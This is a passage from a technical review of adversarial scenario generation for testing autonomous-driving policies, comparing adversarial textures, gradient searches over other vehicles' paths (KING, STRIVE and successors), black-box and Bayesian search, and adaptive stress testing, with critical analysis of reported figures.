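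| Search and scene | Straight | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed, CARLA | 1248 | 1648 | 1353 |
| Random, surrogate | 1265 ± 21 | 2529 ± 169 | 1476 ± 27 |
| Random, CARLA | 1164 ± 23 | 1981 ± 170 | 1792 ± 447 |
| Gradient, surrogate | 1377 ± 87 | 2682 ± 175 | 1523 ± 27 |
| Gradient, CARLA | 1194 ± 10 | 2707 ± 342 | 1808 ± 401 |

In the surrogate, gradients beat random sampling by only 3% to 9%. After the move to CARLA, both methods ended below the undisturbed total on the straight road, so neither found a failure there. They were almost level on the left turn. Gradients did clearly better only on the right turn, where they reached 2,707 against 1,981 for random sampling.

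These attacks transferred to CARLA much better than those that changed paint alone. On the right turn, all of the extra deviation remained, and on the left turn it grew. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues conclude that changing positions as well as textures helps attacks to transfer. That seems plausible, since a hydrant in an awkward place looks much the same in any renderer, while the effect of a colour pattern can depend on details that differ between renderers. But the two experiments used different policies, so their results are only loosely comparable. On the left turn, random sampling transferred just as well, which suggests that the benefit comes from the positions themselves and depends little on the gradient.

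### Painting a mesh on CARLA's own frames

The team also tried the search without a neural background. They used PyTorch3D, a library for differentiable rendering of triangle meshes, to draw the cars and hydrants directly on top of CARLA's frames. The totals were 1,647 ± 38 on the straight road, 1,727 ± 41 on the right turn and 3,397 ± 180 on the left turn.

This works because the search already treats the car's pose as a constant inside the renderer, so the paint can affect the image only through the object's own pixels. The background still has to look right, but the search doesn't need its derivative, so any simulator that supplies images and depths is enough. The neural copy of the background is merely convenient for a scene that exists in CARLA, but it is necessary for a real street or room, where driving 50 rounds with a new paint scheme each time would be impractical.

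Searching on CARLA's frames also removes the mismatch between two backgrounds, but it increased the deviation only on the left turn, to 3,397 compared with 2,240 for the transferred paint. The deviation was about the same on the straight road and 18% lower on the right turn, so differences between the backgrounds cannot explain all of the results. A mesh carries its colours only on its surface, while the grid stores them throughout a volume with soft edges, and that difference may have made some patterns harder to find.

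### One junction and one small policy

All the CARLA results come from one junction, with one hand-made arrangement of objects and the three routes the policy was trained on. The policy, which was small even for 2023, saw one camera image at a time and controlled only the steering. The figures are dated and describe only that policy. A larger one trained on varied streets could be much less sensitive to paint, or sensitive to different paint.

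The tables also give no unit or number of time steps for the totals, so a reader cannot convert 1,702 into metres. The team did not count collisions or lane crossings in CARLA, so the results do not show how often the car would have hit something.

### What later tools changed

The direct follow-up concerns realism. Sun and Zhu (2024), in *Searching Realistic-Looking Adversarial Objects For Autonomous Driving Systems*, propose adding a "Judge", a model that looks at the object throughout the drive and gives it an average realism score $S$ between 0 and 1. Their search would minimise

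$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{S+\varepsilon}\sum_{t=0}^{T}C(x_t),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula backfires if $C$ is the negative cross-track error, as in the study they build on. A realistic object ($S=0.9$) that causes a deviation of 2,000 scores about −2,200, while an absurd one ($S=0.1$) that causes only 500 scores about −5,000, and the search prefers the lower number. Multiplying the sum by $S$ would give the intended effect. Sun and Zhu tested only the simplest kind of Judge, an off-the-shelf vision-language model, and found its scores unreliable. A score that arrives as text also has no derivative, so the gradient search could not use it directly. They report no new drives.

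Most other work on adversarial surfaces attacks the detector, the part of a driving system that locates other road users. *RenderBender* (2024), a survey of attacks made with differentiable renderers, describes several patterns that cover whole cars in CARLA scenes. Li, Lian and Chen started from a realistic car in a radiance field and optimised its texture so that detectors would miss everything around it. They averaged the loss over random positions of the car and over many recorded scenes, so the pattern was not specific to one approach. It cut the average precision of six camera-based detectors by 43% to 61% on images not used in the search. The test used single frames, so it does not show whether a policy would have steered or braked differently.

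A different paper also called *ADV3D*, by Sarva and colleagues (2023) at the self-driving company Waabi, did search in closed loop. The systems they tested drive mainly by laser scanner, for which shape matters more than colour, so they searched over the shape of the vehicle ahead. They described each shape by a few numbers learned from models of real vehicles and used Bayesian optimisation, with 100 rollouts for each of 100 recorded motorway scenes. The worst shapes lowered one system's detection precision from 88.2% to 80.1% and raised its sideways acceleration from 0.19 to 0.27 m/s². Shapes optimised against a replayed drive had almost no effect once the system was in control, with precision at 88.3% and sideways acceleration at 0.21 m/s², which is good evidence for searching in closed loop. The failures were mild, though, since 0.27 m/s² is a gentle movement. The search objective combined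 detection, prediction and comfort, and did not measure departure from a path.

Newer tools address the lighting that the 2023 study left out. In *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) argue that patterns often fail in a simulator because researchers optimise them outside it, without the scene's light and materials. Their software, UNDREAM, renders each frame in Unreal Engine 5 with the pattern already on the object. It then passes the gradient of the vision model's loss to Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer with a copy of the object and camera. Mitsuba updates the texture for the next round. The gradient is approximate because the two programs do not produce identical images, but the pattern is rendered in realistic light at every step. In a demonstration, the attack reduced one model's classification accuracy from 100%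 to 9.5%. The camera follows a preset sequence, so the model's mistakes do not affect later frames.

Gaussian splatting has replaced radiance fields in many driving simulators. It represents a scene as many small translucent blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity, and blends them in order of depth. This is much faster than sampling points along every ray, and the colours remain differentiable. In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) used gradients to alter the blobs directly and make object detectors fail. They also hid patterns that appear only from certain angles. Such patterns threaten software that relies on these scenes, but ordinary paint could not reproduce them. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) used blobs that respond to changes in light to design camouflage for real vehicles. They attributed the fragility of earlier patterns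 partly to coarse simulators such as CARLA and partly to optimising for average conditions, which produces patterns that fail when the view or weather changes slightly.

The most relevant of the new simulators is *DecoupleGS*, by Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), which represents the background and each vehicle as separate sets of blobs and adjusts each vehicle to the local light. UniAD, an end-to-end planner from 2023, had an average path error of 0.76 metres on real images and 0.82 metres on the simulator's images of the same scenes. On images from three rival simulators, the error was between 0.94 and 1.15 metres. If the match is similarly close when the planner is driving, a failure found in such a simulator should weaken less in the real scene than the 2023 paint did. In closed loop, UniAD's driving score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.73 in easy scenes to 0.20 in extreme ones. These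 difficulty levels are preset and differ in traffic density, lighting and the aggressiveness of other drivers. *DecoupleGS* does not search for the worst appearance of anything in the scene.

Research on robot arms has come closest to optimising a surface over a whole task. *Tex3D* (2026) optimises the texture of an object that a robot handles, using frames from the full task and giving more weight to the critical ones. Its renderer separates the object from a fixed background, so gradients need to pass only through the object. But it maximises the change in the robot's commands, not the change in where the robot ends up. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) found that when the camera moved, a three-dimensional object disrupted such robots more often than a flat patch did. Without an extra term to draw the policy's attention to the object, the policy tended to recover once the object left the camera's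 view. The same problem arises with a roadside object, because the ego vehicle passes it within seconds and then has a clear road on which to correct.

None of these projects repeats the 2023 test, which ran a gradient search over paint against a driving policy in closed loop and measured how far the car departed from the road centre. Repeating it with a current planner looks feasible, because *DecoupleGS* runs at 45 frames a second and blob colours have usable gradients. The main new difficulty would be the planner's memory of earlier frames, because the search would have to either pass gradients through that memory or cut them there and accept further error.

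## Searching over the paths of other vehicles

Paint can affect a drive only through the camera, but a moving car can also get in the ego vehicle's way, so a search over its path can produce collisions as well as bad steering. The distance between the two cars depends directly on where each one drives, which makes part of the gradient easy to compute. The harder part is how the policy reacts to the other car, and the main methods differ in how they handle it.

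### Two commands per car at every time step

In *KING*, Hanselmann and colleagues let the search choose an acceleration $a$ and a steering angle $\delta$ for each of the other cars at each time step. A bicycle model turns these commands into a path, and unlike in the 2023 study, the speed can change:

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+a_t\,\Delta t .$$

With $N$ cars and $T$ time steps, the search sets $N\times T\times 2$ numbers. *KING*'s drives last 20 seconds at four steps a second, so $T$ is 80, and four cars need 640 numbers.

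Small early changes to the commands have large effects later. At 10 metres a second, one extra degree of steering for a single step turns a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase by about 0.9 degrees. Five seconds later, the car is 0.8 metres to the side of its old path. An extra 1 m/s² of acceleration for one step puts it about 1.2 metres further along after the same time. The search can therefore cause a collision by adding many slight changes to ordinary driving, without a violent swerve at the end.

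The starting commands come from uneventful traffic. For each test route, Hanselmann and colleagues chose other routes that pass close to it and had a rule-based driver follow them. In each round, the search simulates the whole drive, with the policy reacting at every step. If there is no collision, the search adjusts all the commands together and starts another round.

### The direct and indirect gradient paths

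Suppose there is one other car. Let $s^1_t$ be its state at step $t$, $s^0_t$ the state of the ego vehicle, and $u_k=(a_k,\delta_k)$ the other car's command at step $k$. The chain rule splits the gradient of a cost $C$ in two:

$$\frac{dC}{du_k}=\sum_{t>k}\Big(\underbrace{\frac{\partial C}{\partial s^1_t}\frac{ds^1_t}{du_k}}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial C}{\partial s^0_t}\frac{ds^0_t}{du_k}}_{\text{indirect}}\Big).$$

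The direct part accounts for how the command changes the other car's path and how that path changes the cost. Computing it requires only the derivatives of the bicycle model and the cost. The indirect part accounts for the ego vehicle's response. The other car's new position changes what the policy observes, so the policy issues a different command and the ego vehicle moves differently. Computing this part requires a backward pass through the renderer and the policy at every step.

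*KING* drops the indirect part by stopping the gradient at the policy's observation, so it keeps no derivative of the policy's behaviour. The stop-gradient in the 2023 study removed less, cutting only the effect of the ego vehicle's pose on its view.

The search still finds collisions with the direct gradient, which ignores the policy's reaction, because it mainly minimises the gap between the ego vehicle and the nearest other car. Suppose the other car moves one metre closer and the policy moves the ego vehicle 0.3 metres away. The gap shrinks by 0.7 metres, while the direct gradient gives one metre, which is about 43% too much but in the right direction. The next simulated drive includes the policy's actual reaction, so the search then steers the other car towards the ego vehicle's new path.

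The direct gradient points the wrong way if the policy overreacts. If the policy moved 1.2 metres away, the gap would grow by 0.2 metres, and the search would keep pushing the other car in the wrong direction. If it moved exactly one metre, the gap would not change and the true gradient would be zero. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the indirect part of the gradient matters more as policies get better at avoiding attacks, and this arithmetic supports them.

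The measurements come from AIM-BEV, a neural network that plans from a map-like image of the road and traffic seen from above. It did not drive very well. Its simulation is fully differentiable, so both parts of the gradient could be computed. With 180 seconds of computing time per search, the direct gradient alone produced a collision in 82.5% of searches, compared with 79.2% for the full gradient. With four other cars, the full gradient did slightly better, at 80.0% compared with 78.75%.

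These differences are small. Over 240 searches, 82.5% is 198 collisions and 79.2% is 190, and the lead with four cars is one search out of 80. An earlier version of the paper gives 75.8% for the full gradient, so that figure changed between versions by as much as the two methods differ. The comparison also gave each method equal time. A round took 1.90 seconds with the direct gradient and 3.26 seconds with both parts, so the direct gradient got about 95 rounds and the full gradient about 55. The results show that the direct gradient was good enough for this policy, but not which gradient gives the better direction per round.

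The larger practical gain is that the policy and the sensors no longer have to be differentiable. Using CARLA's ordinary sensor simulation, Hanselmann and colleagues also attacked TransFuser, which drives from a camera and a laser scanner. With four other cars, the search found a collision in at least 80% of the scenarios. In one of them, TransFuser failed to slow down for a car that had stopped inside a junction.

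### A deviation cost has no direct gradient

The shortcut fails completely for the cost that the 2023 study used, the negative sum of the ego vehicle's cross-track errors. This cost does not include the other car's state, so $\partial C/\partial s^1_t$ and the direct part of the gradient are zero. The indirect part is the whole gradient, and *KING* sets it to zero. In the example above, moving the other car one metre closer shifts the ego vehicle by 0.3 metres, but the search would compute no effect and leave every command unchanged.

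In the simulation, another car can influence the ego vehicle before they touch only through what the policy observes. If the gradient cannot pass through the observation, a cost function that depends only on the ego vehicle's motion cannot guide the search. The search then cannot look for hard braking, uncomfortable swerves or lane departures caused by traffic that never makes contact.

A cost that combines distance and deviation is easier to get wrong. The distance term still supplies a gradient, so the commands change and collisions appear, and a tester may not notice that the deviation term has no effect. *AdvSim* could use such a term because its search was black-box and needed no gradient.

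For AIM-BEV, a tester could keep the indirect part, although doing so made each round take about 1.7 times as long. When the policy reads camera images from a renderer without derivatives, the tester needs a differentiable substitute for the policy's reaction.

### When shortening the distance leads the search astray

Distance can be a poor guide even when searching for collisions. In *ReGentS*, Yin, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) moved *KING* from CARLA to recorded city traffic with up to 32 vehicles in a scene. They used Waymax, a differentiable simulator, and computed exact gradients through the whole drive, so dropping the indirect part of the gradient did not cause the problems they found.

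The search can go wrong when the other car is ahead of the ego vehicle. Suppose both are travelling at 10 metres a second, and the other car is 10 metres ahead and 0.2 metres to the left, pointing five degrees left. If it turns one degree further left, it moves forward slightly less, and half a second later the two cars are about two millimetres closer than they would have been. The gradient therefore points towards a larger angle, and after repeated updates the car ends up weaving or leaving the ego vehicle's path, when it could have caused a conflict just by slowing down.

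When a car is behind the ego vehicle, the gradient instead steers it into line and speeds it up until it runs into the ego vehicle, which the policy often could not have prevented. The search can also choose a poor attacker, because *KING*'s cost counts only the nearest car and so only that car receives updates. These updates bring it even closer, so the search may never try another car. In one scene, the search kept a stationary car as the attacker, although a car turning at the junction could have caused a more useful collision.

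Yin and colleagues handled these cases with rules that cancel steering updates for cars ahead that already point away, and exclude parked cars and cars that spend most of the drive in a 45-degree sector behind the ego vehicle. In 149 scenes that had no collision before the search, *KING* produced collisions in 73 (49%) and the modified search in 90 (60%). *KING* had reached about 80% in CARLA, but the traffic, the simulator and the trained policy had all changed, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. The new policy was also weak, with collisions in 25.5% of the unaltered scenes.

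The starting positions limit the search regardless of the gradient. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) points out that methods of this kind start from a recorded moment and usually choose the nearest vehicle as the attacker. They therefore rarely explore threats that begin far away, such as a car still two streets from the junction where it will meet the ego vehicle. The paper's method searches over where the other vehicles start and where they are heading.

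### Searching inside a learned model of traffic

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, which instead adjusts the latent vectors of a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The network takes the map and the last two seconds of motion and generates the next six seconds for every vehicle. It represents each vehicle's future as a latent vector of 32 numbers, which it decodes into accelerations for a bicycle model.

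The advantage of searching over latent vectors instead of commands is that typical latent vectors decode into typical driving, so the search can assign each scenario a probability and penalise unlikely ones. The decoder also adjusts the vehicles to one another as it generates their paths, so the search can move all the traffic at once instead of one attacker chosen in advance. The latent vector is no shorter than a list of commands, which would need only 24 numbers per car for six seconds at two steps a second.

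The planner under test can be a black box. STRIVE gives it a latent vector too, $z^{\text{plan}}$, and the traffic model decodes this into a predicted path $\hat Y^{\text{plan}}$. In every round, the real planner drives through the current scenario and produces its actual path $Y^{\text{plan}}$. The search then adjusts $z^{\text{plan}}$ to reduce

$$\lVert \hat Y^{\text{plan}}-Y^{\text{plan}}\rVert^2-\alpha\log p(z^{\text{plan}}),$$

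where $p$ is the probability under the traffic model and $\alpha$ is a small weight. At the same time it adjusts the other vehicles' vectors to bring one of them into collision with the predicted path. The prediction serves as a differentiable proxy for the planner.

Unlike *KING*, this method supplies a version of the indirect gradient. The decoder makes vehicles react to each other, so moving another car changes the proxy's decoded path, and a deviation cost would have a gradient to follow. However, the reaction comes from the traffic model, not the planner. The fitting step matches the proxy to where the planner went in the current scenario, but not to how it would respond in a different one. If a planner brakes unusually late, the proxy might predict its path correctly but its reaction incorrectly until the next round corrects it.

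STRIVE also avoids the problem of getting stuck on the nearest car. If $d^i_t$ is the distance from vehicle $i$ to the proxy at step $t$, its share of the attack is

$$w^i_t=\frac{e^{-d^i_t}}{\sum_{j,\tau}e^{-d^j_\tau}},$$

and the search minimises the sum of $w^i_t\,(d^i_t)^2$. With two cars at three and six metres at a single time step, the nearer one gets 95% of the weight and the other 5%. The second car keeps a small gradient and can take over if the first one fails to get close. Rempe and colleagues set the weight to zero for any car behind the planner, to discourage deliberate rear-end collisions.

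The same weights relax the realism penalty for the likely attacker. The recordings contain no collisions, so it was difficult for the search to produce one under the full penalty. In the two-car example, the penalty is about 5% of its full strength for the nearer car and about 95% for the other. The background traffic therefore stays ordinary while the car that causes the crash is the least constrained, which fits Cao and colleagues' criticism that STRIVE can send cars down the wrong side of the road. *SaFeR* (2026) restricts the attacker as well, choosing its moves only from those a traffic model rates as likely.

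Rempe and colleagues tested STRIVE on recorded scenes that looked likely to yield a useful collision. Their rule-based planner crashed in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the altered ones. The proxy's path ended up 1.23 metres from the planner's on average, which is small compared with a car's length but enough to turn a sideways collision into a near miss. Generating a scenario with ten vehicles took six to seven minutes. Estimating the planner's gradient by finite differences, with small trial changes to one car's commands, took hours, about 40 times as long.

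STRIVE was compared with a direct search over one car's commands to test what the traffic model contributes. In both cases, the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path. STRIVE's attackers accelerated about half as hard (0.98 m/s² versus 2.00 m/s²) and left the drivable area less often (10.8% of cases versus 16.5%). These results support the claim that STRIVE produces more natural driving, but only for attacks on a car that could not react.

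### Copying the planner's own decision-making

STRIVE assumes the planner is given the exact position of every object. An end-to-end policy has to infer these positions from images, so a full gradient would have to pass through the renderer. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, by a team at the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, avoids the renderer by copying the part of the policy that chooses a path and replacing the part that interprets images.

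The two policies in the study, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, both have this structure. A perception module turns six camera views into a set of internal features $c$, and a planning head turns the features into a path $\tau$. The surrogate keeps an exact copy of the head with its weights frozen. In front of it, a small network called an adapter, $A$, produces the features from the true scene layout $b$, which contains the position, type and recent motion of every vehicle, the lanes, the ego vehicle's state and the navigation command:

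$$\hat\pi(b)=\text{head}\big(A(b)\big).$$

To train the adapter, the team ran each real policy on recorded drives and stored its features and its chosen paths. They then adjusted only the adapter to minimise

$$\lVert A(b)-c\rVert^2+0.1\,\lVert\hat\pi(b)-\tau\rVert^2 .$$

The first term matches the features and the second matches the resulting paths. The adapter has 0.83 million parameters, compared with 86.2 million in SparseDrive and 92.1 million in DiffusionDrive. DiffusionDrive scores several candidate paths and follows the best one, so its output jumps when it switches paths. The team therefore also had to soften the choice to keep it differentiable.

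The search then adjusts one other car's commands. Its cost function pulls that car towards the path the surrogate predicts for the ego vehicle and favours both reaching the meeting point at the same time. Further terms keep the car on the road, clear of other traffic and within realistic limits. The gradient passes through the frozen head, so it includes an estimate of how this planner reacts. Before using the surrogate, the team checked that the copied head reproduced the real paths when given the recorded features, and that the gradients were finite and similar in size across scenes. Neither check shows that the gradient of the complete surrogate points in the same direction as the real policy's.

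To find attacks with different kinds of behaviour, the team uses MAP-Elites to sort them into a 5 × 5 grid. The grid's axes are the time gap between the two cars at contact and the angle of approach. Each scene gets up to 60 searches of 40 gradient steps. Cut-ins and head-on approaches emerge in different parts of the grid without being specified. The team keeps only the attack that comes closest to the ego vehicle in each recorded scene, however many cells were filled.

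### The cost of rendering during the search

Finding 50 scenes took about 30 GPU-hours per planner (one GPU-hour is an hour on one graphics processor). The team rendered video only for these scenes, to use in retraining, which took another 70 GPU-hours. They estimate that a gradient-free search with the real planner would have taken about 4,300 GPU-hours, based on roughly 50 scenes times 60 attempts times 1.4 GPU-hours to render each attempt.

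The estimate favors the gradient-free search in one respect, because it assumes only 60 attempts per scene, while the surrogate search could take up to 2,400 gradient steps. Sixty attempts would probably not be enough to find equally good attacks when a scene has more than a hundred commands to set.

Most of the computing time, however, comes from one slow renderer. Each scene consists of 65 frames from six cameras, or 390 images. At the 45 frames a second reported for the *DecoupleGS* simulator, rendering them would take about nine seconds instead of 1.4 hours, though perhaps at lower quality. A tester with a renderer that fast could run the real planner during the search. The surrogate would still be useful for its gradient, but it would save far less time than the current difference between 30 hours and 4,300.

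### Whether perception is reliable enough to leave out

Feeding the surrogate the true layout makes sense only if the real policy usually detects the other car. The team tested this on DiffusionDrive in *NeuroNCAP*'s near-crash situations. They counted the other car as detected if DiffusionDrive's detections included it for at least half the time it was between 5 and 35 metres away. The table gives the share of drives with each outcome.

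| Position of the other car | Detected, crash | Detected, no crash | Missed, crash | Missed, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary ahead | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Oncoming | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| From the side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All drives | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

DiffusionDrive had detected the other car in 95.9% of its crashes, and SparseDrive in 95.8%. The result depends only mildly on how detection is defined. If the car must appear 70% of the time to count as detected, DiffusionDrive's share falls to 89.3%.

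This is good evidence that DiffusionDrive rarely overlooks an ordinary car in plain view, but weaker evidence that perception played no part in the crashes. Two cars approaching each other at a combined 20 metres a second go from 35 to 5 metres apart in a second and a half. A policy that first detected the other car halfway through would have about one second left before contact and would still count as having detected it. Late detection probably explains few crashes, since DiffusionDrive found the car 84% of the time even beyond 15 metres. But the test does not check whether the policy judged the car's speed correctly, so a crash in which it mistook an oncoming car for a parked one would count as a planning failure.

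Undetected cars also matter more in oncoming traffic than they do overall. All the crashes with an undetected car involved oncoming traffic, where DiffusionDrive crashed in about 79% of the drives in which it failed to detect the car and 56% of those in which it detected it.

A search through this surrogate cannot find failures that depend on how a scene looks. The adapter trains on the real perception module's features, so it can learn the errors that module regularly makes for a given layout. But its input is the true layout, which does not include glare, darkness or unusual paint, so it cannot reproduce the errors they cause. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) made DiffusionDrive choose unsafe paths by altering its camera images, and this search would miss such failures. The surrogate may also handle a hidden car too well, since the layout can include a vehicle that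 a lorry blocks from the camera's view.

The search controls one car and no pedestrians or cyclists, so it can't find a crash that takes two other cars to set up, or one caused by a child running into the road. Its surrogate also misses many planning failures. On recorded scenes, it predicted only 54% of DiffusionDrive's collisions and 57% of SparseDrive's.

The attacks it found are therefore not a reliable guide to a planner's weaknesses. Attacks against SparseDrive included cut-ins, head-on approaches and sudden braking in front of the ego vehicle, while those against DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, with almost no head-on approaches. The team interprets this concentration on cut-ins as a weakness of DiffusionDrive. But in the team's own *NeuroNCAP* tests, DiffusionDrive crashed in 57% of the drives with an oncoming car, more than in any other category.

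## Comparison with random, rule-based and black-box search

A gradient search is worth setting up only if simpler searches would miss the failures it finds or take much longer to find them. How many they miss depends mainly on how many parameters the scenario has and how common failures are.

### Random directions in many dimensions

Let θ contain $d$ parameters, and let $g$ be the gradient of the deviation that the search tries to increase. A small change $\delta$ then raises the deviation by about $g\cdot\delta$. Among all changes of length $r$, the best one points along $g$ and gains $r\lVert g\rVert$. A change in a random direction gains $r\lVert g\rVert\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is its angle to the gradient. The squared components of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and $\cos\varphi$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. The largest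 of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.25, so for large $d$

$$\frac{\text{best of 50 random steps}}{\text{one gradient step}}\approx\frac{2.25}{\sqrt d}.$$

In *KING*, four cars have 640 commands in total, so the ratio is about 9%. For the 2023 hydrant, which has five million colour values, the ratio is 0.1%. Drawing more random directions helps little, since even a million would raise the ratio to only 19% with 640 parameters.

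Random search does better if it keeps each random step that helps and undoes the rest. It then gains an average of $0.4/\sqrt d$ of a gradient step per rollout, where $d$ is the number of parameters. With 640 parameters, 50 rollouts make about 80% of the progress of one gradient step, while a gradient search takes 50 steps in the same number of rollouts.

The argument assumes that the cost is nearly linear over the length of a step, that the gradient is accurate and that both methods take steps of equal length. On a jagged cost, the gradient's advantage can vanish, as it nearly did when the 2023 team searched over object positions. The advantage also shrinks when there are few parameters, because a random step is more likely to point close to the gradient direction. The formula does not hold in that case, but an exact calculation for five parameters shows that the best of 50 random steps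 changes the cost by about 85% as much as the gradient step.

A tester can also draw random scenarios from the whole permitted range instead of taking small steps, and may accept any failure rather than look for the worst. If 2% of the scenarios in that range cause a collision, 50 draws will find at least one collision 64% of the time, regardless of how many parameters a scenario has.

### KING against black-box search

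Hanselmann and colleagues compared their gradient search with several black-box methods. Each method searched for ways to make the AIM-BEV policy collide on 80 routes, with one, two or four adversaries, and had 180 seconds per route on one graphics card. A collision counted only if every adversary had stayed on the road and clear of the others.

CMA-ES, the best of the black-box methods, samples a batch of candidates, then shifts and reshapes its sampling distribution towards the better ones. SimBA makes random changes and keeps those that help. Bandit-TD estimates a gradient numerically from extra rollouts.

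| Search | One adversary | Two | Four | All | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.50% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 66.67% | 1.38 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 63.75% | 68.75% | 63.75% | 65.00% | 1.73 |
| SimBA | 60.00% | 71.25% | 61.25% | 64.17% | 1.38 |
| CMA-ES | 67.50% | 75.00% | 62.50% | 68.33% | 1.40 |
| Bandit-TD | 37.50% | 30.00% | 21.25% | 29.58% | 4.43 |
| Full gradient | 78.75% | 72.50% | 76.25% | 75.83% | 3.27 |
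| Direct gradient | 86.25% | 82.50% | 78.75% | 82.50% | 1.90 |

(The full-gradient row uses the paper's earlier figures. The three Bayesian figures average 65.4%, so one number in that row is off by a single search.)

The paper's abstract claims a success rate 20% higher than that of black-box optimisation. This is a relative gain over CMA-ES, equivalent to 14 percentage points, or 34 of the 240 searches. Random search found a collision in two thirds of the searches, four searches fewer than CMA-ES.

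The gradient method's lead over the best black-box method was 19 points with one adversary, 7.5 with two and 10 with four. The dimension argument implies that the lead should have grown with the number of adversaries, because the number of commands rises from 160 to 320 to 640. The comparison counted any valid collision, however slight, so a method could score well without getting near the worst case.

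The search times suggest that some routes were easy and others hard. Random search found collisions in half of its searches within 9.7 seconds per route, or about seven rollouts. The remaining time allowed more than 120 further rollouts on each unsolved route, but these raised the share by only 17 percentage points. If every route had offered the same chance of a collision per rollout, 130 rollouts would have solved practically all of them. The direct gradient reached the halfway point only slightly sooner, at 7.8 seconds, but it left 42 searches without a collision, compared with 80 for random search, so its advantage was almost entirely on the hard routes.

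AIM-BEV was a weak driver, so collisions were easy to find on many routes. If a policy failed in one random scenario out of 10,000, the same 130 random rollouts would find a failure about 1.3% of the time. Random search would probably do much worse against a current planner, although the gradient search might find fewer collisions too.

### Hand-written junctions

The same team ran AIM-BEV through CARLA's hand-written scenarios on 82 short routes across junctions in Town10, one of the simulator's maps. Cars filled every available starting point, and on each route several vehicles entered the junction from different directions at once. AIM-BEV collided on 17.48% of the routes, averaged over three runs. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's exact state collided on 3.66%, so most of the scripted situations could be driven without a collision.

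The search's 82.5% and the scripted 17.5% measure different things, so they do not show that the search is nearly five times as effective. The scripted figure is the share of single drives that ended in a collision. The search figure is the share of routes on which the search found a collision within 95 attempts, adjusting each attempt in response to the one before. The maps, route lengths and amounts of traffic also differed.

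Per rollout, the scripts compare well with the direct gradient, producing one collision for every six rollouts. The direct gradient needed about four rounds to reach the halfway point, so its first 120 collisions took at most about 1,000 rollouts, or one collision for every eight. But a tester who reruns the scripts will find much the same 14 failures, and cannot use them to search harder on the 68 or so routes that the policy passed.

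### Bayesian optimisation with few parameters

Bayesian optimisation did slightly worse than random search in *KING*'s contest, which says more about the number of parameters than about the method. Its statistical model gives every untried θ a predicted score $\mu(\theta)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(\theta)$, and a common rule is to try the θ with the highest

$$\mu(\theta)+\kappa\,\sigma(\theta),$$

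where $\kappa$ sets how much the search favours unexplored scenarios. The model is informative only near points it has tried. Ten values for each of five parameters make 100,000 combinations, and a smooth model can cover these reasonably well from a few dozen rollouts. Ten values for each of 640 parameters make $10^{640}$. The model is then uncertain almost everywhere, and its choices are little better than random.

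Abeysirigoonawardena, Shkurti and Dudek (2019), in *Generating Adversarial Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators*, described the paths of other road users with a small set of parameters, which suits the method. They then retrained the policy on the collisions they found.

A tester searching over a single parameter does not need Bayesian optimisation. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) uses it to find the arrival time, between 6 and 18 seconds, that produces the narrowest miss between a pedestrian and a car in CARLA. The search takes 60 simulations for each simulated pedestrian, and the paper acknowledges that trying evenly spaced values would also work. With the same number of simulations, those values would be 0.2 seconds apart.

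Fitting a model to earlier trials can help a search find failures much more often. *Where World Models Break* (2026) tests neural networks that predict how a scene will develop, using a library of 12,016 candidate inputs and 64 trials per search. Random search found a prediction error above the threshold of 1.60 in 10.9% of searches, compared with 40.6% for standard Bayesian optimisation and 54.7% for the paper's own method. But the average worst error differed by only 4%, from 1.512 for random search to 1.572 for the best method. Because the threshold is just above these averages, a small difference in the errors found can produce a large difference in success rates.

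Some black-box methods handle high dimension better by estimating a local gradient from their trials and stepping along it. In *GRAPE* (2026), which attacks image classifiers by adjusting about 1,000 values, random search needed 9.4 times as many queries as the paper's method, and global Bayesian optimisation needed 7.5 times as many. Random search averaged 3,222 queries, so *GRAPE* needed about 340, well below the thousand or so needed to test each value separately. *GRAPE* did not test a driving policy, and a rollout takes far more computation than a query to an image classifier. The result still suggests that local search is the first black-box method to try on a list of several hundred commands.

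### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing asks for the most probable scenario that ends in a failure, instead of the most severe one. The tester supplies a probability distribution for the disturbances $e_t$ at each time step, such as changes in a pedestrian's pace or errors in a sensor reading. The search then solves

$$\max_{e_0,\dots,e_{T-1}}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log p(e_t\mid x_t)\qquad\text{subject to a failure by step }T.$$

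If the disturbances are normally distributed, each one adds a penalty of half its squared size, measured in standard deviations. One lurch of three standard deviations and nine nudges of one standard deviation each have the same total penalty, 4.5, but when the effects add up, the nudges move the pedestrian three times as far. The search therefore tends to find failures that build up from small, ordinary deviations. The distribution determines which behaviour counts as realistic, so the tester doesn't have to set a separate penalty for each kind of strange behaviour, but the results are only as good as that distribution.

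According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a systematic review, adaptive stress testing was first used to test aircraft collision avoidance. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences and spends more rollouts on the promising branches. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning. The learned adversary found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and it used less computation.

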